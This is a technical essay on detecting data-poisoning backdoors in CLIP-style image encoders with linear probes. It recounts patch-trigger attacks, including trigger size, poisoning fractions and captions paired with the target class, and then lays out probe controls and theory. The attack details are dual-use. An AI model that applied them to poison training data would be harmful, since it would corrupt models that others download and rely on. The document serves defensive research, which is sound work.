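# Linear probes on image embeddings as a test for data-poisoning backdoors

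## Background: poisoned training data, image embeddings and linear probes

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by inserting chosen examples into its training data. Image models are an easy target because developers train the large ones on millions of captioned pictures from the web without anyone looking through them first. Anyone who posts a captioned picture online has some chance of contributing to the training set.

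An attacker with that sort of access can plant a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. The trigger could be a colour filter, a faint overlay or a physical object in the scene. The simplest is a patch, a small pattern pasted on the image.

An image model with a backdoor gives an answer chosen by the attacker, called the target class, when an image contains a trigger. For example, the trigger might be a small black-and-white checkerboard pasted into the upper left corner, and the target class might be "banana". An ordinary model labels a photograph of a dog "dog" with or without the checkerboard. The backdoored model labels the dog "banana" when the checkerboard is present, and does the same with a truck or a church. It labels all three pictures correctly without the checkerboard, so its owner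 has no particular reason to suspect anything.

Researchers usually score such an attack with two numbers, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) define in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that get the attacker's answer. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that get the right answer. The attacker wants a high attack success rate without a change in clean accuracy. A model that guessed at random among 1,000 classes would give the attacker's answer for about one triggered image in 1,000, so an attack success rate of 50% is about 500 times what chance would produce.

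*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an attacker can put a backdoor into a model. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies examples and the victim runs the training. In training manipulation, the attacker also alters the training objective, then publishes the finished model for others to download. An attacker who only poisons data has much less control over what happens inside the network.

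Suppose a defender suspects that the checkerboard patch triggers a backdoor in a model. One proposed test is to freeze the model (leave its weights as they are), collect its internal representations of many pictures with the patch and many without, and train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. How to interpret a success depends on what those representations are and how the model uses them to produce an answer.

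### From a photograph to an answer

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's embedding. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the embedding has 1,024 numbers when the encoder is ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 512 when it is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The arrow's direction matters, as does which other arrows point the same way, but the individual numbers need not mean anything by themselves.

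CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a method for training such an encoder from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It uses two encoders, one for images and one for text, which produce embeddings in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of N pictures with their N captions and computes the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption. Cosine similarity is 1 for two arrows that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Of the N × N combinations, N are true pairs and the other N² − N are wrong pairings. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers the similarity of the rest. For picture number j the quantity to minimise is

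loss(j) = −log [ exp(s(j,j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(j,k)/τ) ]

where s(j,k) is the similarity between picture j and caption k, and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply differences in similarity count. A matching term runs the other way, from each caption to all the pictures. Radford and colleagues trained on 400 million pairs in batches of 32,768. A photograph with the caption "our dog on the lawn" thus moves a little towards its own caption at each step, and away from 32,767 others.

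The caption is the only supervision, with no separate label such as "dog", so whoever writes the caption decides where training moves the picture's embedding. A poisoned example is a picture with a checkerboard patch and a caption about bananas. If the training set contains enough of these, each with a different picture, the checkerboard is the only thing the pictures have in common, and linking it to bananas lowers the loss on all of them.

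An embedding does not name anything yet. There are two usual ways to get a name out of it.

The first is zero-shot classification, which needs no further training. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a dog", runs these captions through the text encoder, and picks the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity with the picture. A small difference in similarity can produce large odds. Radford and colleagues capped the scaling factor 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a picture with similarity 0.30 to the dog caption and 0.25 to the banana caption gets odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1, in favour of "dog". To change the prediction, an attacker only needs to make the picture more similar to the wrong caption than to the right one.

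The second way is to train a downstream classifier. The user drops the text encoder, computes embeddings for labelled images, and fits a linear classifier to them. The classifier gives an embedding z a score w_c · z + b_c for each class c, with weights w_c and constant b_c fitted to the labelled examples, and predicts the class with the highest score. On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, a fully trained linear classifier beat the zero-shot method by 10 to 25 percentage points, so users with enough labels have a reason to prefer it.

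Radford and colleagues point out that zero-shot classification, like a linear probe, uses a linear classifier, but its weights come from the text encoder instead of from labelled images. Both methods keep the image encoder frozen, and their output depends on the image only through its embedding. An attacker who corrupts the encoder might therefore affect users of either method without knowing anything about their tasks.

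### Two classifiers with one name

Papers on backdoors often call the downstream classifier a "linear probe". The proposed test for a patch also uses a linear probe, so the two are easy to confuse.

The term goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a linear classifier to each layer of fully and partly trained networks to measure how well a linear boundary could separate the classes. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe has its own adjustable parameters but must not change the network it measures. They also noted that the labels need not come from the network's original task, so a researcher can test whether a layer holds information about any chosen factor.

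The patch probe is a linear classifier that a defender trains on frozen embeddings to detect whether an image contains the patch. Given the embedding of the patched dog, the probe should output "patch". The downstream classifier, which the attacker wants to fool, should output "dog" for the same embedding, but will output "banana" if the attack has worked. The downstream classifier's training pictures don't have to contain any checkerboards. The defender deliberately includes them in the probe's training pictures, so the probe can only test for a trigger that is already known or suspected.

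Huang and colleagues report a linear-probe accuracy of 49.2% on ImageNet, the standard 1,000-class collection of labelled photographs, for an encoder that they had poisoned with a patch. That figure measures how well a downstream classifier names ordinary objects, not whether patched and unpatched pictures are separable. A reader who mistook it for a patch-probe score would wrongly conclude that the patch was hard to find.

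### The attack of Carlini and Terzis

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) first demonstrated backdoors in CLIP-style models. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images, after adding patched images with captions that named a target class. The patch was a 16 by 16 pixel checkerboard on a 224 by 224 pixel image, or about 0.5% of the area. Poisoning 0.01% of the data, roughly 300 images, gave the attack a success rate of about 50% against zero-shot classification. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on ordinary test images.

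It was surprising that poisoning one picture in ten thousand was enough. Earlier backdoor attacks that left the labels of the poisoned pictures correct had needed to poison about 1% of the training data on average. For a dataset the size of CLIP's, that would be millions of pictures. It is hard to imagine anyone poisoning that many unnoticed, but one in ten thousand is more feasible.

The attack could have left the image encoder without a backdoor. In ordinary supervised training, an attacker can give a picture the wrong label, and the model can only learn to map the picture to that label. With CLIP, the attacker can pair a picture of a dog carrying the trigger patch with a caption about a banana, and training can match the two by moving either the picture's embedding towards the caption's or the caption's towards the picture's. Only the first puts a backdoor in the image encoder. Carlini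 and Terzis used varied captions to make that outcome more likely, since changing how the encoder treats one patch is simpler than changing the embeddings of many sentences.

They also varied the size of the dataset and the encoder. Three hundred poisoned pictures worked about as well in a dataset of 3 million as in one of 50,000, but 75 became less effective somewhere above a million. Larger encoders were easier to backdoor. The attack never succeeded on encoders with 1 million parameters but did so consistently on those with 30 million. These comparisons measured how similar the embeddings of patched pictures were to one another, because counting misclassifications reliably would have required training far more models.

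Two of their other findings bear on any test for the patch. The zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable when a downstream classifier on the same encoder was not, which they left unexplained. They also found that targeted poisoning, which makes the model misclassify one particular picture and uses no trigger, succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned examples in 3 million. Even a perfect patch probe would miss this attack because it involves no patch.

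### What recent work reports

Huang and colleagues repeated the patch attack with "banana" as the target class. With the same 0.01% of the training data poisoned, they got an attack success rate of 100% with a ResNet-50 encoder, compared with 50% in the original attack. They had no direct explanation for the difference. The choice of target may explain it, since they picked banana partly because it appears often in the captions, while Carlini and Terzis drew target classes at random. The training settings also differed. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, they poisoned ten times as much of the data, 0.1%, and got a success rate of 99.8%.

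The poisoned ResNet-50 had a zero-shot accuracy of only 17.0% on ImageNet, probably because a few million image-text pairs is a small training set for CLIP and not because of the poisoning. Retraining without the most suspicious tenth of the data stopped the attack, but accuracy was still only 16.2%.

Success rates are not always high, though. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, attacked undefended models for comparison with their own defence. The patch attack succeeded 93.25% of the time when they poisoned 0.5% of a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. When they poisoned 5% of two smaller collections, it succeeded 31.0% of the time on MSCOCO and 6.9% on Visual Genome.

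The pattern doesn't hold for the number of poisoned pictures either. Those two collections each have about 100,000 training photographs, so 5% is about 5,000 pictures, roughly the same as 0.5% of a million. Perhaps so small a dataset leaves the encoder generally poor at matching pictures to class names, so that even a strongly marked picture may not be embedded closest to "banana". Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. The result suggests some caution about assuming that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough for any dataset, although *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports much the same dependence on absolute number for language models.

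Other recent figures come from attacks that poison a much larger share of the data, on models that have already had their main training. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy fine-tuned a trained CLIP encoder (trained it further on a smaller dataset) with 10% of the images poisoned. Their patch attack succeeded 98.18% of the time on one dataset and 93.18% on another. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, found that image triggers that did poorly at 1% poisoning became reliable at about 5%, with uneven effects on ordinary performance. Neither result shows what poisoning 0.01% of a web-scale dataset would do.

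Secondary sources blur such distinctions. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, a review by Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), lists a success rate above 90% for Carlini and Terzis, but their headline figure is 50% with 0.01% of the training data poisoned.

A backdoor can also arise without an attacker, so finding one does not prove that anyone poisoned the data. Huang and colleagues found that Conceptual Captions contains 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption. They reconstructed one trigger pattern for that caption from their own model and another from a public model with a larger training set. Pasting these patterns on ImageNet test pictures produced a birthday-cake prediction 92.38% and 98.92% of the time, respectively.

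In all these attacks the wrong answer comes from the embedding, so we can look for signs of the attack there. But detecting the trigger patch with a linear probe does not establish that the encoder has a backdoor, because an unpoisoned encoder may also register something as conspicuous as a checkerboard in the corner. Alain and Bengio found that even the random layers of an untrained network made handwritten digits easier to classify, cutting a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%. We need to know whether the attack leaves a mark in the embeddings that a linear classifier can find, and if so, what the mark would mean.

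## How to build the patch probe and what to compare it with

The patch probe needs two groups of images that differ only in the patch. The easiest way to get them is to take ordinary photographs and make a patched copy of each. Both groups then contain the same subjects, so a linear classifier can't separate them just because one has more dogs. If it does separate them, that shows same-image separability, meaning that it can distinguish patched images from the same images without the patch.

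The test is cheap to run. Most of the work goes into the comparisons needed to interpret the result.

### The procedure

Suppose the defender has 2,000 photographs from outside the encoder's training set. None of them shows a banana, because a backdoored encoder should place a banana near "banana" with or without the checkerboard. The steps are:

1. Resize and crop each photograph to the encoder's input size, such as 224 by 224 pixels.
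2. Copy each photograph and paste the patch on the copy.
3. Run originals and copies through the frozen encoder, and divide each embedding by its length.
4. Assign 1,500 photographs at random to a training set and the other 500 to a test set, keeping each original with its patched copy.
5. Fit a linear classifier to the 3,000 training embeddings.
6. Score it on the 1,000 test embeddings.

Cropping comes before pasting because CLIP's usual preprocessing cuts the sides off a wide photograph, which could remove a patch in the corner. Dividing each embedding by its length matters because zero-shot classification uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. Without this step, a probe might detect a patch that changed only the embedding's length, even though that change couldn't affect a zero-shot answer.

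Splitting by image instead of by photograph could put the plain dog in the training set and the patched dog in the test set. A probe that had partly memorised this dog as "no patch" would then tend to misclassify the patched copy, making the score too low. With several patched versions of each photograph, memorising could raise the score instead. Near-duplicates cause the same problem, so the safest split keeps all pictures from one source on the same side. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) kept each photographer's pictures in a single set when they trained linear classifiers to recognise cameras and their settings from embeddings.

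### Fitting and scoring the classifier

The usual choice of classifier is logistic regression. Like the downstream classifier, the probe gives an embedding z a score w · z + b, which it then turns into a probability:

p(patch | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

Fitting means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 for a patched image and 0 for an unpatched one. The last term penalises large weights. The defender chooses its strength, λ, by cross-validation within the training photographs. The probe answers "patch" when the score is above zero.

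A simpler classifier uses the difference of means. If m₁ is the average patched embedding in the training set and m₀ the average unpatched one, then

w = m₁ − m₀ and b = −w · (m₁ + m₀) / 2

Since every photograph is in both groups, w is the average shift that the patch causes, and b puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. This method has nothing to tune, but it ignores how much ordinary photographs vary along w. If the patch shifts embeddings slightly in a direction that also separates indoor from outdoor scenes, the variation between scenes could hide the shift. Logistic regression can tilt w away from that noisy direction. Reporting both results is useful because a patch that only logistic regression can find probably has a subtler effect on the embeddings.

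Accuracy is the share of test images that the probe classifies correctly. Half of them carry the patch, so guessing gives 50%. The other common measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random patched image gets a higher score than a random unpatched one:

AUC = (1 / n₁n₀) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[sᵢ > sⱼ]

where i runs over the n₁ patched test images, j over the n₀ unpatched ones, and the bracket counts 1 when the patched image has the higher score s (and one half for a tie). Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on b, so it can stay high when accuracy collapses. If the defender fades the patch until every score falls below zero, the probe will answer "no patch" every time and have an accuracy of 50%. The AUC may still be 0.95 if the patched images score higher than the rest.

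### Why a perfect training score can mean nothing

A defender with only 200 photographs (400 images) will probably find that the probe separates the training set perfectly. In 512 dimensions, the probe could do the same with randomly assigned labels.

Points are in general position when they have no accidental alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane. Given n such points in d dimensions, a flat boundary can produce exactly

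2 Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ C(n − 1, i)

of the 2ⁿ possible divisions into two groups, where C(n − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n − 1. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the result to the nineteenth-century mathematician Schläfli. They state it for boundaries through the origin, and the constant b has the effect of adding one dimension.

In *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, Orhan (2014) proves the formula by adding one point at a time. If a flat boundary that divides the old points in a given way can pass through the new point, shifting it slightly can put the new point on either side, so the old division gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Repeating this step produces the sum.

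When n is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2ⁿ, so every labelling is linearly separable. A line can divide three points in a plane in all 8 ways. With four points, it can produce only 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two it can't produce are those that give one pair of opposite corners one label and the other pair the other label. In 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can produce any labelling of up to 513 images. It can produce exactly half of the labellings of 1,026 images, but fewer than one in a million of the labellings of 1,200.

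Real embeddings are not randomly scattered, so these counts are only a guide. Separating 400 training images in 512 dimensions proves nothing, however clean the separation, and the problem is worse with the 1,024 dimensions of a ResNet-50 encoder. Only the score on held-out photographs is evidence, because a probe that has just memorised random labels will get about half of those photographs wrong.

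### Traces of the editing

The probe might get a good held-out score by detecting the editing instead of the patch. For example, if the defender saves the patched copies as new JPEG files and leaves the originals alone, the copies have been compressed one extra time, and the probe might detect that.

This is a realistic worry. Ramos and colleagues applied different amounts of JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing to ImageNet pictures, then trained linear classifiers on the embeddings from 47 frozen encoders. With CLIP-type encoders, the classifiers recognised the amount of each with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 17% by chance for compression and 33% for sharpening and resizing. Such changes can be imperceptible to people.

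Detectors of AI-generated images have already had this problem. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found that detectors trained on GenImage, a large collection of real and generated images, had partly learned to recognise JPEG compression and image size. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) reduces the problem by compressing the generated images at a quality close to that of the real ones.

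The defender can keep the patching procedure from leaving traces other than the patch by treating originals and copies identically, ideally pasting the patch in memory and saving neither image. To check the procedure, the defender can make sham copies by pasting a square of each photograph back in the same place and running the result through the remaining steps. A probe trained to separate the sham copies from the originals should score 50%. If it scores higher, the procedure is leaving a trace of its own.

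### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The defender can also check whether the procedure produces a good score from meaningless labels. For each photograph in the training and test sets, the defender tosses a coin to decide which of the two versions to label "patched", then fits and scores a probe as before. With 500 test photographs, chance alone will often move the score about two points from 50%, so the check needs several repetitions. A score that stays well above 50% suggests that information is leaking from the training set to the test set.

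*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same idea on language models. Its probes predict whether a model's internal state at a given point in a chain of reasoning is enough to recover the answer. The answer can be recovered more often from early positions than from late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes with the same data splits and penalties. All 50 real probes had a higher AUC than their controls, by 0.284 on average for one model and 0.263 for the other. Shuffling labels within each photograph controls for picture content in the same way.

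The practice goes back to Hewitt and Liang's work on probes for grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "dog" might be labelled a verb wherever it appears. These labels contain no information about grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

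Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, which is a good reason to keep a patch probe linear. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople because the result depends on the probe's abilities as well as on the representations it is trained on.

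A similar control for images would give each kind of object a random label. For example, all dog images might be labeled "patch" and all truck images "no patch", and the test would use new images of dogs and trucks. But a high score would be hard to interpret. By the counting formula, a flat boundary in 512 dimensions can divide the average embeddings of 100 classes in any way, so the probe will succeed if the encoder separates the classes well.

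Language researchers have had the same difficulty. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By that gap, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests suggested it was the most selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a probe cannot use anything in the representation to predict random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is rather unlike real language, because the best model for it is a pure memoriser.

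For the patch probe, shuffling within photographs is probably the better control. Memorising classes cannot help the probe, since each class has as many patched images as unpatched ones. High selectivity would still not tell the defender whether the encoder has a backdoor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but an encoder without a backdoor can also encode a checkerboard.

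### Clean encoders register small overlays too

An unpoisoned encoder will probably register the patch, particularly if the patch is coloured. In an ordinary CLIP image encoder, linear probes can detect simple colours such as red and yellow at every layer, at least in photographs of fruit and vegetables. Shapes such as a sphere become easier to detect in the later layers. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) identifies one component in a late layer of a CLIP encoder that encodes colours. It also finds a component in a larger CLIP encoder that encodes letters, including those in watermarks. Like a patch, a watermark is added on top of the picture and has little to do with the scene.

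An overlay can change the answers of a model that nobody has backdoored. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) drew a thin red circle around different parts of a bird and had CLIP match each circled part to a name such as "beak". CLIP got 58.2% right, compared with 25.5% when they cropped the picture around each part and 8.2% for random guessing. The circle also made CLIP more likely to describe a person as a criminal or a missing person. The researchers suspect that this association comes from news pictures, where red circles often mark such people. They found that circled pictures were rare in a public collection of web images, so an encoder can apparently learn to respond to an overlay from very few examples.

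A high probe score is therefore likely whether or not the suspect encoder has a backdoor. Plots of embeddings are ambiguous for the same reason. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) shows original and triggered images forming disjoint clusters in a poisoned CLIP encoder, but we need to see the same images embedded by a clean encoder to tell whether the backdoor causes the separation.

### The reference encoder and the control patch

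A reference encoder is an encoder of the same design trained without the poisoned examples. The defender repeats the procedure on it with the same photographs, patch and split. If the probe does just as well on the reference encoder, its success on the suspect encoder is not evidence of poisoning.

The two encoders should also share a training method. Ramos and colleagues found that CLIP-type models kept the most information about image processing and that self-supervised models, which train on images without captions or labels, generally kept the least. Their experiments suggest that CLIP-type models keep more because they are trained without strong image augmentation, which randomly alters pictures during training. A self-supervised reference could therefore make a clean CLIP encoder look suspicious.

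Each encoder needs its own probe, because the same direction can mean different things in two embedding spaces. Leask and Al Moubayed found that a probe trained on a base language model sometimes transfers badly to its fine-tuned version, partly because of simple transformations of the space, so the information may still be there in a different direction.

One reference encoder may not be enough, because results can vary between training runs. Carlini and Terzis trained eight models for each setting when they measured how unusually similar the embeddings of patched pictures were. With encoders of 5 million parameters, the same attack could score 5.4 or 0.3 on their measure. With 30 million parameters, the scores ranged only from 5.1 to 5.9. Each model took roughly 100 GPU-hours to train, so eight reference encoders would take about 800.

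A researcher who planted the backdoor can train reference encoders without the poisoned images, but a defender who downloaded the model usually can't, because they lack the training data or don't know which examples to remove. A public model of the same architecture is a weaker substitute because it will also differ from the downloaded model in other ways.

A control patch helps with some of those differences. It has the same size, contrast and position as the trigger but played no part in the poisoning. If the trigger is a checkerboard, for example, the control could be black and white stripes. If the suspect encoder is just more sensitive to small pasted squares, the stripes should become easier to detect too. The control patch shouldn't look too much like the trigger, though, or it might also set off the backdoor.

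### An invented example

With two encoders and two patches there are four probes to train. Suppose that in each case the probe's scores follow two normal distributions of equal width, one for patched images and one for unpatched. If their averages are δ standard deviations apart and the threshold lies halfway between them, then

accuracy = Φ(δ/2) and AUC = Φ(δ/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. A separation of 2 gives an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84%. A separation of 4 gives Φ(2), or 98%. The invented results are:

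| | Control patch (stripes) | Trigger patch (checkerboard) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference encoder | δ = 2, accuracy 84% | δ = 2, accuracy 84% |
| Suspect encoder | δ = 2, accuracy 84% | δ = 4, accuracy 98% |

The 98% means little on its own. The evidence comes from comparing how much the trigger stands out from the control patch in each encoder. The gap is 4 − 2 = 2 standard deviations in the suspect encoder and 2 − 2 = 0 in the reference encoder. Poisoning might explain the difference of 2 standard deviations between these gaps.

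Changing one of the other cells can remove the evidence even if the 98% stays the same. If the stripes also had a separation of 4 in the suspect encoder, that encoder would just be more sensitive to pasted squares. A defender who had tested only the checkerboard would see 84% against 98% and wrongly infer a backdoor. If instead the checkerboard had a separation of 4 in both encoders and the stripes 2 in both, the checkerboard would simply be the more conspicuous pattern, and a defender without a reference encoder would make the same mistake.

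The pattern in the table shows that the suspect encoder treats this particular patch differently, which a single high score can't show. The defender would also want to see the difference persist across several reference encoders. The pattern does not prove that the suspect model has a working backdoor, because a model may not use everything that a probe can find in its embeddings.

### When every probe scores close to 100%

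A checkerboard in the corner may be so easy to find that accuracy can barely rise. Suppose its separation is 6 in the reference encoder and 8 in the suspect one. The gap is again 2 standard deviations, but the accuracies are 99.87% and 99.997%, a difference of about one mistake in 1,000 test images. The AUC has the same problem, since it already reaches 99.8% at a separation of 4.

The defender can report the separation itself by dividing the difference between the average scores by their standard deviation. This still works when the probe makes no mistakes, but it relies on the scores being roughly normally distributed.

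It would also help if the defender made the task harder by fading or shrinking the patch by the same amount in all four cases, but a much weaker patch may no longer work as a trigger. Carlini and Terzis found that patches of 2 by 2 pixels could not backdoor a model, but patches of 4 by 4 pixels began to work. They used the same patch size for poisoning and testing, so a backdoor planted with a 16 by 16 checkerboard might need more than 4 by 4 pixels of the checkerboard to trigger it.

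Training the probe on fewer photographs does not change the trigger. If the probe needs 20 photographs with the suspect encoder and 500 with the reference encoder, the patch is much easier to find in the suspect encoder's embeddings, even if both probes eventually reach 100% accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how easily a probe learns the labels by the number of bits needed to send them to someone who already has the embeddings. Labels that a probe can learn from a few examples take fewer bits. The paper also argues that this measure needs less tuning than control tasks.

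### Moving the patch

If the patch is always in the upper left corner, the probe may have learned only that something odd is there. A vision transformer makes this especially easy. ViT-B/16 cuts each image into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, so a checkerboard of that size in the corner fills the first tile exactly. If the defender moves the checkerboard 8 pixels right and 8 down, it covers parts of four tiles.

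The defender can train the probe with the patch in some positions and test it in others. AUC is the better measure for this, because moving the patch may lower all the scores without changing their order. The defender still needs the reference encoder and the control patch, because a clean encoder may well recognise a checkerboard anywhere in the image.

If the probe fails when the patch moves, the result is harder to interpret, because the encoder may still have a backdoor that only works in one position. When Carlini and Terzis poisoned 75 pictures with the patch always in the upper left corner, the effect on the embeddings weakened if they moved the patch at test time. With 75 randomly placed patches, there was almost no effect. Above about 300 poisoned pictures, random placement gave the stronger attack, and it worked equally well wherever the patch was at test time.

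## What a working backdoor implies about the embeddings

Zero-shot and downstream classifiers both apply a linear rule to the embedding and use nothing else from the image. So if a patch changes their prediction, a linear probe can detect the change in the embedding. But a patch can make a detectable change without affecting the prediction, so a successful probe does not imply a backdoor.

### From a changed answer to a linear boundary

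Suppose an attacker's patch makes a classifier call cats bananas. The original class y is "cat" and the target class t is "banana". The argument has three premises:

1. The classifier gives each class c the score w_c · z + b_c, where z is the embedding, and answers with the highest-scoring class.
2. It answers "cat" for every unpatched cat.
3. It answers "banana" for every patched cat.

"Cat" must outscore "banana" for an unpatched cat, and "banana" must outscore "cat" for a patched one. Subtracting the cat score from the banana score gives

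(w_t − w_y) · z + (b_t − b_y) < 0 for every unpatched cat

(w_t − w_y) · z + (b_t − b_y) > 0 for every patched cat

These inequalities describe a patch probe with weights w_t − w_y and constant b_t − b_y. The probe separates the patched cats from their originals without error, and it needs no training because its weights come from the classifier. In zero-shot classification, the weights are the embedding of "A photo of a banana" minus the embedding of "A photo of a cat", and the constant is zero.

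Real attacks sometimes fail and real classifiers make mistakes. With equal numbers of patched and unpatched cats, the accuracy of this ready-made probe is at least

(attack success rate + clean accuracy) / 2

where both rates are for cats. An attack success rate of 90% and a clean accuracy of 80% guarantee a probe accuracy of 85%. The true figure could be higher, since an unpatched cat that the classifier mistakes for a fox still counts in the probe's favour if "cat" outscores "banana".

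The formula also implies that the attack success rate on cats is at most 2A − clean accuracy, where A is the accuracy of the best possible linear probe on cats. For example, if no linear probe is more than 60% accurate and the classifier recognises 95% of unpatched cats, the patch can make it label at most 25% of cats as bananas. A defender never knows A exactly, because a probe fitted to a limited number of photographs may be worse than the best one.

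The guarantee is weak for a poor classifier. If the classifier recognises only 20% of unpatched cats, even an attack that always succeeds guarantees only 60% probe accuracy. The guarantee also requires a linear classifier. If a user trains a small neural network on the embeddings instead, the boundary between cats and bananas may be curved, and a successful attack would only show that the patch changes the embeddings somehow.

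### Why one boundary may not work for every class

The probe's weights, w_t − w_y, depend on the original class, so the boundary that separates patched cats from unpatched cats may be useless for separating patched dogs from unpatched dogs.

For example, an encoder could produce an embedding that is a single number z, and the classifier's scores could be −z for "dog", 0.5 for "banana" and z for "cat". Unpatched dogs have z = −1, unpatched cats have z = 1, and the patch moves both to z = 0. The attack always succeeds, because "banana" has the highest score at z = 0. But the patch raises z for dogs and lowers it for cats, so no single cut-off separates the patched animals from the unpatched ones. A linear probe trained on equal numbers of both animals could get at most 75% right, while separate probes for cats and dogs would get all of them right.

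Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a shared boundary is much easier to find. Carlini and Terzis found that pairs of patched images had a cosine similarity of about 0.78 in a backdoored encoder, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs. For embeddings of length 1, the average similarity between pairs is the squared length of the average embedding. The average patched embedding therefore has length √0.78, or about 0.88, and the average ordinary one has length √0.1, or about 0.32. In the direction of the average patched embedding, patched images average 0.88 and ordinary images average at most 0.32. That one direction should provide most of the separation between patched and ordinary images in every class.

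Some papers assume a shared pattern from the start. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe the attacker's aim as making a patched image far more similar to the target caption than the original image was. If every patched image scored above some similarity threshold and every original scored below it, similarity to the target caption would be a single probe for all classes. This condition is stronger than attack success, which only requires each patched image to be more similar to the target caption than to any other caption.

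*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) assumes that triggered images lie on a common "hyperplane", meaning that certain features take the same values in all of them. This doesn't guarantee a shared boundary either, because a boundary must have the triggered images on one side and the clean images on the other. The patched cats and dogs above all have z = 0, yet no cut-off isolates them. A defender who gets a poor score on mixed photographs should therefore try separate probes for each class before concluding that the patch is harmless.

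### A separable patch that changes nothing

The converse is false, because a linear probe can separate patched images from their originals even when the patch doesn't change the classifier's answer. For example, an embedding could have three coordinates, which are the score for "cat", the score for "banana", and a value the classifier does not use. A patch that changes only the third coordinate could make the images separable without affecting the answer.

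| Image | Embedding | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched cat, either encoder | (0.9, 0.3, 0) | cat |
| Patched cat, clean encoder | (0.9, 0.3, 0.2) | cat |
| Patched cat, backdoored encoder | (0.3, 0.9, 0.2) | banana |

In both encoders, a probe that predicts "patch" whenever the third coordinate is above 0.1 is always right. But the patch changes the cat image's predicted label only in the backdoored encoder, where the banana score minus the cat score rises from −0.6 to +0.6. In the clean encoder, this difference stays at −0.6. Dividing each embedding by its length would change these numbers slightly but not the predicted labels.

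A real classifier may not have a coordinate that has no effect on its output. With 1,000 classes and 512 dimensions, the differences between class weights can span all 512 dimensions, so almost any shift will change some scores. But for the backdoor to work, the shift must be big enough to change which class has the highest score. If the patch moved the cat to (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), the probe would work just as well, but the classifier's output would still be "cat".

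### The assumption that a clean encoder gives the same embedding

The converse would hold if clean encoders did not respond to the patch at all. Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, make this assumption when they define a backdoor formally. Writing f for the clean encoder, f* for the backdoored one, x for an image and x* for the same image with the trigger, they assume

f*(x) = f(x) = e, f(x*) = e, but f*(x*) = e*

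In the idealized case, a clean encoder gives an image the same embedding e with or without the trigger, and only a backdoored encoder gives the triggered image a different embedding, e*. A patch probe on a clean encoder would then never do better than guessing, so any reliable success would reveal a backdoor without the need for a reference encoder.

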